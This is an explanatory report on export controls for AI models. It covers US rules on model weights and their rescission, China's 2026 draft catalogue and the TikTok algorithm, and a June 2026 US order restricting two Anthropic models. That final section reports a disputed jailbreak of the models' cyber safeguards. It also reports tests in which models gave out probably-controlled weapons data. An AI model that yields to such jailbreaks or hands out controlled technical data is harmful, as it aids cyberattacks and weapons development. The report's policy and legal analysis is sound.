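A company can download an open model, train it further and keep the result secret. The entry excluded such a model unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two figures:

$$\text{limit} = \max\left(2.5 \times 10^{25},\ \tfrac{1}{4}B\right)$$

The 25 percent was a share of $B$, not of the computation used for the open model the company started from. The fixed figure applied until $B$ passed 10<sup>26</sup>. BIS's explanation gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the entry itself, which was the binding text, gave it as 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

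Suppose the open model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and $B$ is also 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If a company adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the entry does not cover the new weights, even though the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If it adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the exclusion no longer applies, and the entry covers the new weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning would not come close to the limit. Training a 500-billion-weight model on another billion tokens takes 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about one eight-thousandth of the allowance. The company would have to train on 8.3 trillion tokens to use up the allowance, a quarter as many as in the original 33-trillion-token example.

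### Fine-tuned, compressed and distilled copies

If the original model was closed and already above the threshold, the same billion-token fine-tune was controlled, as was every other fine-tune of that model, because later training only adds to the count. Read literally, the entry covered even a small adapter, since an adapter's numbers are values learned in training for a model above the threshold. But the entry did not mention adapters, and a developer could have argued that training the adapter itself took very little computation.

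Compressing a model did not remove it from the control either. Under a note on models trained abroad, the entry still covered them after fine-tuning or quantization. BIS wrote no matching note for American models, but the heading depended on how much training a model had received, not on the exact values of its weights, so a compressed copy was presumably still covered.

Distillation needed a separate rule because the new model contains none of the original's weights. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the computation that produced the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the computation used to train it.

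For example, a company might train a small model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens generated by a closed model with 500 billion. Training the small model takes 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and generating the data takes about 10<sup>24</sup>. If the large model took 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, those operations count toward the small model's total, so the small model is controlled. If the large model's weights had been published, the total would be 1.06 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about one percent of the threshold.

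BIS anticipated some ways around this rule. A company that divided the work among several closed models still had to count the training compute of the largest one, and earlier versions of a model counted as the same model. But a company that kept the generated data below ten percent did not have to count any of the closed models' training compute, and an inspector could not tell from the small model's weights where its training data came from.

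The rule therefore classified a distilled model according to the model it was distilled from. That made sense as a way to protect the original developer's work, but two small models with the same abilities could be classified differently if one was distilled from a closed model and the other from an open one.

### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the entry to foreign models through a foreign direct product rule. Under such a rule, the United States claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The 2025 rule for weights treated a data centre as a factory, and applied if a "major component" of it was a controlled chip or server. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology.

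If a French laboratory had trained a closed model in Paris with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s, the weights would have been subject to the EAR even if no American had worked on them. Finishing the training on uncontrolled chips would not have changed this.

BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers with foreign parent companies. If a US subsidiary of an Indian company rented chips in Virginia to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

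### Who could receive the weights

Exports needed a licence for every destination, but License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) eased this requirement for companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten European Union countries. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in these places could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security standards.

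| Recipient | Location of the weights | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Its data centre in India | Exception AIA |
| French company | Its branch in Singapore | Exception AIA |
| Indian company | India | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Indian company's subsidiary | London | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The Indian company could still have used the model through a website or programming interface, because BIS wanted to restrict where the weights were stored while letting people around the world benefit from the models. The Indian engineer who opened a weights file in San Francisco would not have needed a licence either, if the engineer was a permanent regular employee of an American company. Without that exemption, the global requirement could have disrupted research at the American laboratories it was meant to protect.

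The review policy was less clear, because BIS described it in three ways. In one passage of its explanation, BIS applied a presumption of denial to every licence application. In another, it applied the presumption only to destinations outside the list of partners. The binding regulation applied it to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the list. An American company that wanted to keep weights at its own office in Shanghai would have faced a presumption of denial under both passages but not under the regulation. BIS would probably still have refused the licence, but the company could not have learned that from the regulation.

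### Twenty-two months on paper

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it.

The announcement did not remove ECCN 4E091 from the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the plan to rescind the 2025 rule was not yet a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they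 take effect, and BIS had not sent the instruction.

The entry was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still required a licence for models above the threshold, although the government had publicly said it would not enforce the requirement. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period whether parts of the 2025 rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule removed ECCN 4E091 but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States therefore no longer claims control over weights trained abroad, though it still claims control over the chips used to train them.

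BIS never enforced the entry, so there is no record of how well it worked. No exporter had to prove a training total to an official in a dispute, and no licence decision tested the ten percent rule for generated data. The entry is evidence of how officials thought a model could be defined, but it does not show whether companies would have complied.

### How an exporter would classify weights now

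Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in November 2026 does not include a new entry for weights, so a developer has to look for an existing class that fits. The developer starts with the US Munitions List, which might cover a model developed specifically for a weapon. On the Commerce list, weights trained to write exploits might fall under the intrusion software entries, either 4E001.c if BIS treats weights as technology or 4D004 if it treats them as software.

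A specialized model could also contain technology for another controlled product. If a company trains a model on its confidential designs for a controlled turbine, and the model can reproduce the steps that give the turbine its controlled performance, an official could reasonably argue that the weights contain the "required" technology, as a manual would. The argument is much weaker for a general model that learned engineering only from textbooks.

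None of these entries fits a general-purpose model well, so the closed weights of such a model are most likely EAR99. Restrictions on particular users and uses still apply, and BIS can require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. BIS could also put a category of weights in the temporary series that once held the satellite-image software.

Published weights generally remain outside the EAR under the general exclusion for published technology and software, so the removal of 4E091 did not affect their status.

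### Where controls could still affect open models

In 2026 the debate shifted from closed weights to open ones, especially those from China. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". It also reported that the debate included liability for companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

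Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints are the decision to publish, the chips that train and run the model, and the companies that offer it as a service.

The US government could require a licence before an American developer publishes its weights. This would be the most effective point at which to control a new American model, because nobody else would yet have a copy. Just Security objects that developers would have to check users' identities, which would destroy open access, and that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends assessing models one by one. A licence to publish also raises the question of prior restraint,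 as the encryption cases did. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. An American licence would not affect a Chinese laboratory that publishes its own model.

Chip controls do limit how much computation that laboratory can use for its next model. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited the computing resources of Chinese companies, though DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open models. A second article in Just Security similarly argues that controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open releases and fine-tuning spread innovation across many countries.

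Chip controls do much less to stop someone from running a model that is already public. A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so holding it in memory requires 13 H100s, or four H100s if it is stored at four bits per weight. The November 2026 limit on remote access is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so it could restrict a company that serves millions of customers but not a small group running one copy.

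Controls can also apply to the service through which most people use a model. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that restricting chips matters less in the long term than the debate suggests, and that cloud services, programming interfaces, identity checks and monitoring deserve more attention. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that the companies providing access to models are often the best placed to act, and it recommends that the government abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A hosting company can identify its customers, watch for misuse and close an account, even if it did not develop the model. A customer who loses the account can still download the weights, but would have to rent chips and do the technical work to run them.

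## China's technology catalogue, from TikTok's algorithm to the 2026 draft on AI

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI models with a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the entry for model weights that BIS removed a month later. The proposal would add models, agents and computing clusters to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not freely export. In 2020, China had used that catalogue to control the kind of algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users.

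### How the catalogue works

China's commerce and science ministries publish the catalogue together. It has two parts, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research center. The first part lists technologies that nobody may export. The second part is much longer and lists restricted technologies, which in practice require an export licence.

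Separate licensing regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or cooperation, so licensing a patent or sharing trade secrets can count as an export, just as a sale can. A company with a restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the government before it holds substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it applies for the export licence.

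Each entry names a technology and lists "control points", the parts of it that the government controls. Some control points include measurements, but many are only short descriptions. In July 2025 the ministries added a technology for making battery cathodes, removed three other entries and modified one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

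### The listing of TikTok's algorithm

On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business within 90 days. Two weeks later, while ByteDance was negotiating with American buyers, the Chinese ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. One of the new restricted technologies was personalized information push services based on data analysis.

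The entry did not name TikTok or set any threshold for users, accuracy or computation. Read literally, it would also cover a program that suggests novels to customers of an online bookshop. Because the wording was so broad, officials did not have to describe how TikTok's algorithm worked. ByteDance also could not escape the entry by changing a technical detail, as a programmer could with the American entry for satellite-image software. But other companies could not tell from the entry which recommendation systems the government cared about.

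Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told state media that ByteDance should consider suspending the talks. The rule about letters of intent explains the advice, because ByteDance was already negotiating over newly restricted technology. The company said it would comply. That September, it planned a partnership with Oracle and Walmart in which it would keep the algorithm and Oracle could only inspect the source code. American courts blocked Trump's ban on the app, and the sale never took place.

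The revision changed 53 entries, many of them unrelated to TikTok, and the list dated from 2008 and was due for an update. But the timing of the revision gave the Chinese government a veto over the most valuable part of the sale.

#### A licensed and retrained copy

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that again required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. The law also barred that business and ByteDance from cooperating to run a recommendation algorithm.

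Chinese and American officials reached a framework agreement in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said it included licensing TikTok's algorithm, and that the Chinese government would review the technology export under Chinese law. The White House said the American company would lease a copy of the algorithm and retrain it. The deal closed in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping 19.9 percent of a new joint venture. TikTok announced that the venture would retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data, and that Oracle would secure it in its US cloud.

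ByteDance therefore licensed the algorithm instead of selling it. The licence terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of the original system the joint venture received or whether ByteDance still supplies updates.

The catalogue's description probably still covers the algorithm after retraining. The entry depends on what the technology does, and a system retrained on American data still pushes personalized videos to users. The joint venture may replace every weight while keeping ByteDance's code, its choice of signals to measure and its training methods. Wang's reference to a technology export also suggests that Chinese officials regarded the licensed copy as controlled when it left China.

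The licensing rules apply to transfers out of China. If American engineers retrain a copy already in Texas, they send nothing out of China, even if the result fits the catalogue entry perfectly. A later update from ByteDance's engineers in Beijing would be a new transfer. If the joint venture wrote its own recommendation system from scratch, no transfer would have occurred.

The American and Chinese governments had reasons to describe the same copy of TikTok's algorithm differently. American officials needed retraining to make the copy independent enough of ByteDance to satisfy the 2024 law, while Chinese officials could treat it as Chinese intellectual property that an American company was allowed to use.

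### The 2026 draft

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published the draft on 16 October and took comments until 15 November. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministry's spokesperson said in a published Q&A, CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that most entries include technical limits. These limits are a clear change from the entry that covered TikTok.

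#### Large models

A Chinese magazine article, Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the draft's limits. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The parameter limit matters for models that use only some of their weights at a time. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights but uses 60 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use, training takes

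$$6 \times (6 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 1.08 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, about a ninth of the computation threshold. The model is restricted anyway because of its size. An official can also check this limit from the file alone.

The ranking is harder to apply. Models rank differently on different benchmarks, so officials would need to decide which ranking counts. A developer's model could also gain or lose restricted status because of a competitor's actions. If an American company released a better model, the tenth-ranked model would drop to eleventh and no longer fall under this part of the control. Similarly, the threshold in BIS's 2025 entry could rise when someone published a better open model.

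Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for public technology does not cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but it ranks in the top ten. The draft would not restrict its weights because DeepSeek has published them in full.

A second test concerns training data and applies whatever the model's size. The draft prohibits the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restricts the export of those trained on "important data". Chinese data security law defines both categories and treats core data as the more sensitive. The test has a reasonable basis, because a model can memorize parts of its training data and reveal them later. But officials would have to rely on the developer's records to apply it.

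#### Agents

The draft restricts an agent technology if it meets any one of three sets of limits:

| Ability | Limits, all of which apply |
|---|---|
| Planning | Divides a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing it and 90 percent success on the steps |
| Working with other agents | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85 percent consistency |
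| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90 percent accuracy in choosing them and 90 percent success when combining three or more |

These percentages depend on the tasks in the test. The same agent might complete 95 percent of the steps in booking a trip and 70 percent of those in repairing a program. An agent can also reach the planning limit without finishing many whole tasks. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes all 20 in about 12 percent of its attempts ($0.9^{20}$).

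An agent's score also depends on the model connected to it. Suppose a company in Shenzhen sells agent software that works with 250 tools and chooses the right one 85 percent of the time. A customer then connects a stronger model, and the figure rises to 93 percent. The combination may now meet the limits. An exporter would need to know which model to use in the test before it could classify the software.

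Another entry applies to agents that make fast strategic decisions. It requires at least 20 decision-making steps or 10 simultaneous agents, control of at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and better performance than 90 percent of people on standard strategy benchmarks. Rong links this entry to military uses but notes that it might also cover the technology behind AI players of games such as *StarCraft II*. The commercial games themselves would remain exportable.

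The draft prohibits exports of high-performance agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. This adds a purpose test to the performance limits, similar to the "specially designed" test in US rules. The test would be easiest to apply to an agent built for a single government customer.

#### Clusters and chips

The entries on computing clusters cover technology for systems of at least 10,000 accelerator cards, including fast connections, scheduling and ways to continue training when some chips fail. A company would need a licence to sell a complete design for such a data centre to a customer in the Middle East, or to transfer the source code of its management software.

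The computing power of ten thousand cards depends on the chip. With H100s, the total would be about 158 million TPP, 13 times the American limit on remote access, but many Chinese chips are much slower. The number of cards is still a sensible limit here, because the listed methods deal with the difficulty of making many chips work together.

The draft restricts chip design technology but not finished chips, so a Chinese company could sell an advanced chip abroad but could not freely transfer its drawings, according to Rong. US officials restrict finished chips as well, because they want to limit what a foreign buyer can compute. China's approach is better suited to stopping foreign companies from learning how to make the chips.

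### Which ways of supplying a model count as exports

A weights file does not fit easily into this division between technology and products, so the ministry explained which forms of overseas business it meant to cover. Its spokesperson said the main question was whether restricted technology leaves China. The table compares the ministry's explanation with BIS's 2025 entry for weights.

| Way of supplying a covered model | China's 2026 draft | US 2025 entry |
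|---|---|---|
| Installing closed weights on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Licence, with an exception for many companies from the US and partner countries |
| Installing them in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available | Exception available to US developers in most countries |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the control | Outside the control |
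| Lightweight use on a customer's device | Outside the control | No general exemption |
| Publishing the weights for the first time | Automatic licence | No licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the control | Outside the control |

China and the United States both left hosted access out of these controls, although the US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 later put the American position in dispute. China's exclusion is more explicit, but it refers to models in the restricted category, so it does not clearly protect a service based on a prohibited model. The prohibition also describes models that "provide services" after training on core data.

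The treatment of models on customers' devices is unusual because the customer may receive a working set of weights. A company could presumably use a restricted model to make a small one for phones, then sell the small one abroad without a licence. Under the 2025 US entry, the training compute of a large closed model could count toward the total for a small model distilled from it. The Chinese approach is easier for exporters to follow, provided officials explain how small a model must be to count as lightweight.

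The United States and China differ more on open release. An American developer generally does not need permission to publish weights, whereas under the Chinese draft, publishing a restricted model is an export that needs a licence, even if the ministry grants it automatically. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models already open remain outside the controls and that future releases can receive automatic licences.

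On its present terms, the draft does not mean the end of large open Chinese models, a possibility Saillofest (2026) raises in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*. The ministry says exporters with automatic licences can proceed almost as soon as they report. But it would learn of each covered release and could later make approval slower or harder to get. It would have much less power over weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

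### Registration before the list is final

From 16 October, without waiting for the final catalogue, the Ministry of Commerce required exporters to register before exporting any technology in the draft, including under deals they had begun but not completed. They must report the parties, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. The ministry expects them to decide for themselves whether a technology is covered.

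Registration is required when a company transfers ownership of a domestic technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and when the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party. The ministry can also notify a company that some other transaction needs registration. This power is somewhat like BIS's "is informed" letters, although registration is a lighter requirement than a licence.

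Rong connects the new controls to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. In December of that year, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. A rule covering only shipments of code might have missed such a deal, because a foreign buyer can gain control of a technology by buying the company that owns it.

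China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports a warning from the trade lawyer Ting Peng that registration under the draft could also affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and company sales.

### Security, safety and competition

The ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Its stated purposes were to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and support international cooperation. One proposed prohibition covers AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, which the ministry said attackers could use against infrastructure, defense and government systems. The draft also restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Defenders also need that technology, so officials will face the same problem as the governments that tried to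 control intrusion software in 2013.

Chinese analysts gave a more commercial explanation in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), arguing that China now exports technology as well as importing it and needs to keep its core technologies from leaking abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the draft in China's competition with the United States. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator cited by China Money Network, thought the draft showed how fragile the two countries' trade truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautioned that most export controls are not bans.

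The safety explanation fits the entry on malicious code, but it does not explain the top-ten test, because a dangerous model does not become safer when a competitor overtakes it. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they were no longer advanced. That makes more sense if the government wants to protect a technological lead than if it wants to keep a harmful capability from people who would misuse it.

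## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department named the models in a letter to the company instead of putting them on a control list, and lifted the restriction 18 days later. By contrast, China's 2026 draft, which came four months after the order, leaves out models that foreign customers use over a network.

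### From release to restoration

Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

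At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is generally anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered transfers to a Canadian in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas.

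Anthropic turned both models off for everyone within hours, but kept its other models available. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to check the nationality of, by its own count, hundreds of millions of customers. An internet connection roughly indicates a user's location but not their citizenship, and many of the people covered by the order were in the United States.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the listed organizations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The new terms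 were much easier to follow because Anthropic only had to know which organization a user worked for.

According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned that day.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was.

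*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export control a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

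Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic did not think any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it also monitored use of the model and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It argued that if every company had to withdraw models over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

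These accounts are partly compatible, since a demonstration that exposes only minor flaws can still give officials good reason to fear that the same weakness would expose serious ones. But outsiders cannot tell which side judged the risk better, because the government has not published its evaluation and Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns before Lutnick declared the safeguards adequate.

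Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which is evidence of hostility but does not show that Lutnick shared the motive or that the safeguards were sound.

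### The powers behind the letter

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions because they pose an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing such use, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person in the world.

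The government could reply that a foreign intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto or Boston under a false name. That would justify extending the control beyond users in China. It is a weaker reason for covering Anthropic's own engineers, because the company could identify them.

Such letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used them to restrict semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

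The second power, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide restriction better because it is not limited to military intelligence in a few countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Both powers apply to exports, reexports and transfers, so the government had to treat each model as an item subject to the EAR and its use as a transfer of the model.

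The first step is easier, because weights plausibly count as technology or software, and BIS's 2025 entry had covered them. But Lutnick's letter controlled "models", and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any product for which the models were necessary information, as the definition of technology requires. The word "models" has been in that definition since at least 1996, when it could not have referred to anything like Fable 5.

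The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems unlikely to succeed for a closed model like Fable 5, which the public could buy access to but could not download and pass on.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for litigators, used Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Suppose one of them sent a request from Toronto to Anthropic servers in Virginia. The servers would run the model and send its answer back to Toronto, while the weights stayed in Virginia.

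If the same developer had typed the request during a visit to New York, nothing would have left the country, so the government would have needed the deemed export rule.

That rule requires a release, which is hard to show under BIS's 2016 statement on potential access. Having the password to a folder but never opening it would be potential access. A Fable 5 account gives less access than that, because the user cannot open the weights. BIS also said that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release.

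Another problem is that the rule excludes object code. If a model is more like object code than technology, the rule would not cover even giving the Canadian developer a complete copy in New York. It would be odd to control the developer's use of the model but not possession of it. The government can avoid this result only by treating the model as technology or source code.

#### Cloud services

The government's main difficulty with users abroad is a set of opinions on cloud computing that BIS issued between 2009 and 2014. Under these opinions, remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on the opinions for years and that BIS still had them on its website in June.

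Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to services such as online design or accounting software. The government might try to distinguish AI from ordinary computing by arguing that a company renting a server usually brings its own program, while Anthropic's customers pay for abilities they could not build themselves. But customers of online design or accounting software also pay for a program they do not possess.

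BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips is consistent with these opinions because it controls transfers of the chips and does not treat each rental as an export. But Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains contestable statements about whether past remote-access arrangements were legal, so BIS may not accept that its earlier opinions settle the matter.

#### Distillation

Distillation gives the government a better argument for treating access as release. Someone who can use an account to recover most of a model's ability has obtained something valuable, even without the weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

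The Harvard Law Review essay's comparison with reverse-engineered object code is persuasive as a reading of the regulations, though it may understate how practical distillation has become. Even so, distillation requires a very large number of answers. The risk of it could justify limits on bulk use or checks for networks of false accounts, but it does little to explain why a developer in Toronto should need a licence to ask one question.

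#### What a narrower order would have covered

The law was clearer for the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export controls. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers. Those employees included some of the researchers the company might have needed to repair its safeguards.

A sanctions law might not have worked better. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings that export law does not. But the act's Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials," and a court might put a model's answers in that category. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the private letter that BIS can send to one company.

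### Answers as controlled technology

The theory that an answer might itself be controlled technology avoids the dispute over release, because the answer certainly reaches the user.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law supports this. The EAR and ITAR define controlled information by its content and use, not by who wrote it. Instructions for making a controlled radar part are therefore controlled whether an engineer or a model writes them.

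The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist who had classified defense articles for the State Department's export office. The testers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, and did not try to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

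The Institute presents the tests as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct. Their accuracy affects the legal result as well as the danger, because wrong instructions are hardly "necessary" for making a weapon. The Institute also keeps the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the controls, which makes the result hard for others to check. The tests also concerned the State Department's rules, while Lutnick's order relied on the Commerce Department's.

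#### The published exclusion and the exporter

Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat information that the published exclusion covers. According to the article, the exclusion will not always apply, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and because a reply to one customer is not publication to the world. The second reason matters only when the content is new, since a page from a public manual is still public when a model repeats it in a private chat.

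The article treats the company that runs a closed model as the exporter, because that company decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the company may still be liable if a customer tricks the model into giving out controlled information.

Complying would be very difficult. A specialist may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. The rules that apply also depend on the recipient. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A developer usually has no reliable way to know a user's nationality or location. Blocking every question that might touch on aerospace, electronics or advanced manufacturing would make the model much less useful to engineers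 and students.

The article recommends that officials focus on the most sensitive fields and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. For developers' foreign employees, it recommends plans that combine staff screening, training and records of what people ask internal models. Universities and defense companies already use similar plans.

#### Whether this theory supports the June order

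The theory about answers has a firmer legal basis than the theory about access, but it supports a narrower control. Commerce could require a licence for particular answers, but most of the answers Legion received would have been about software for lawyers.

The fit is imperfect even for hacking, because the control list excludes exploits themselves and any explanation shared to fix a flaw. The June letter also named the models without specifying which answers were a problem or which controlled items they might help someone develop.

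Commerce could defend a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that it cannot stop dangerous answers if the filters do not work. Rozenshtein observes that this defense would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most a form of potential access.

### Questions in Congress and in court

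Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried officials, and whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and what would persuade officials to lift the order.

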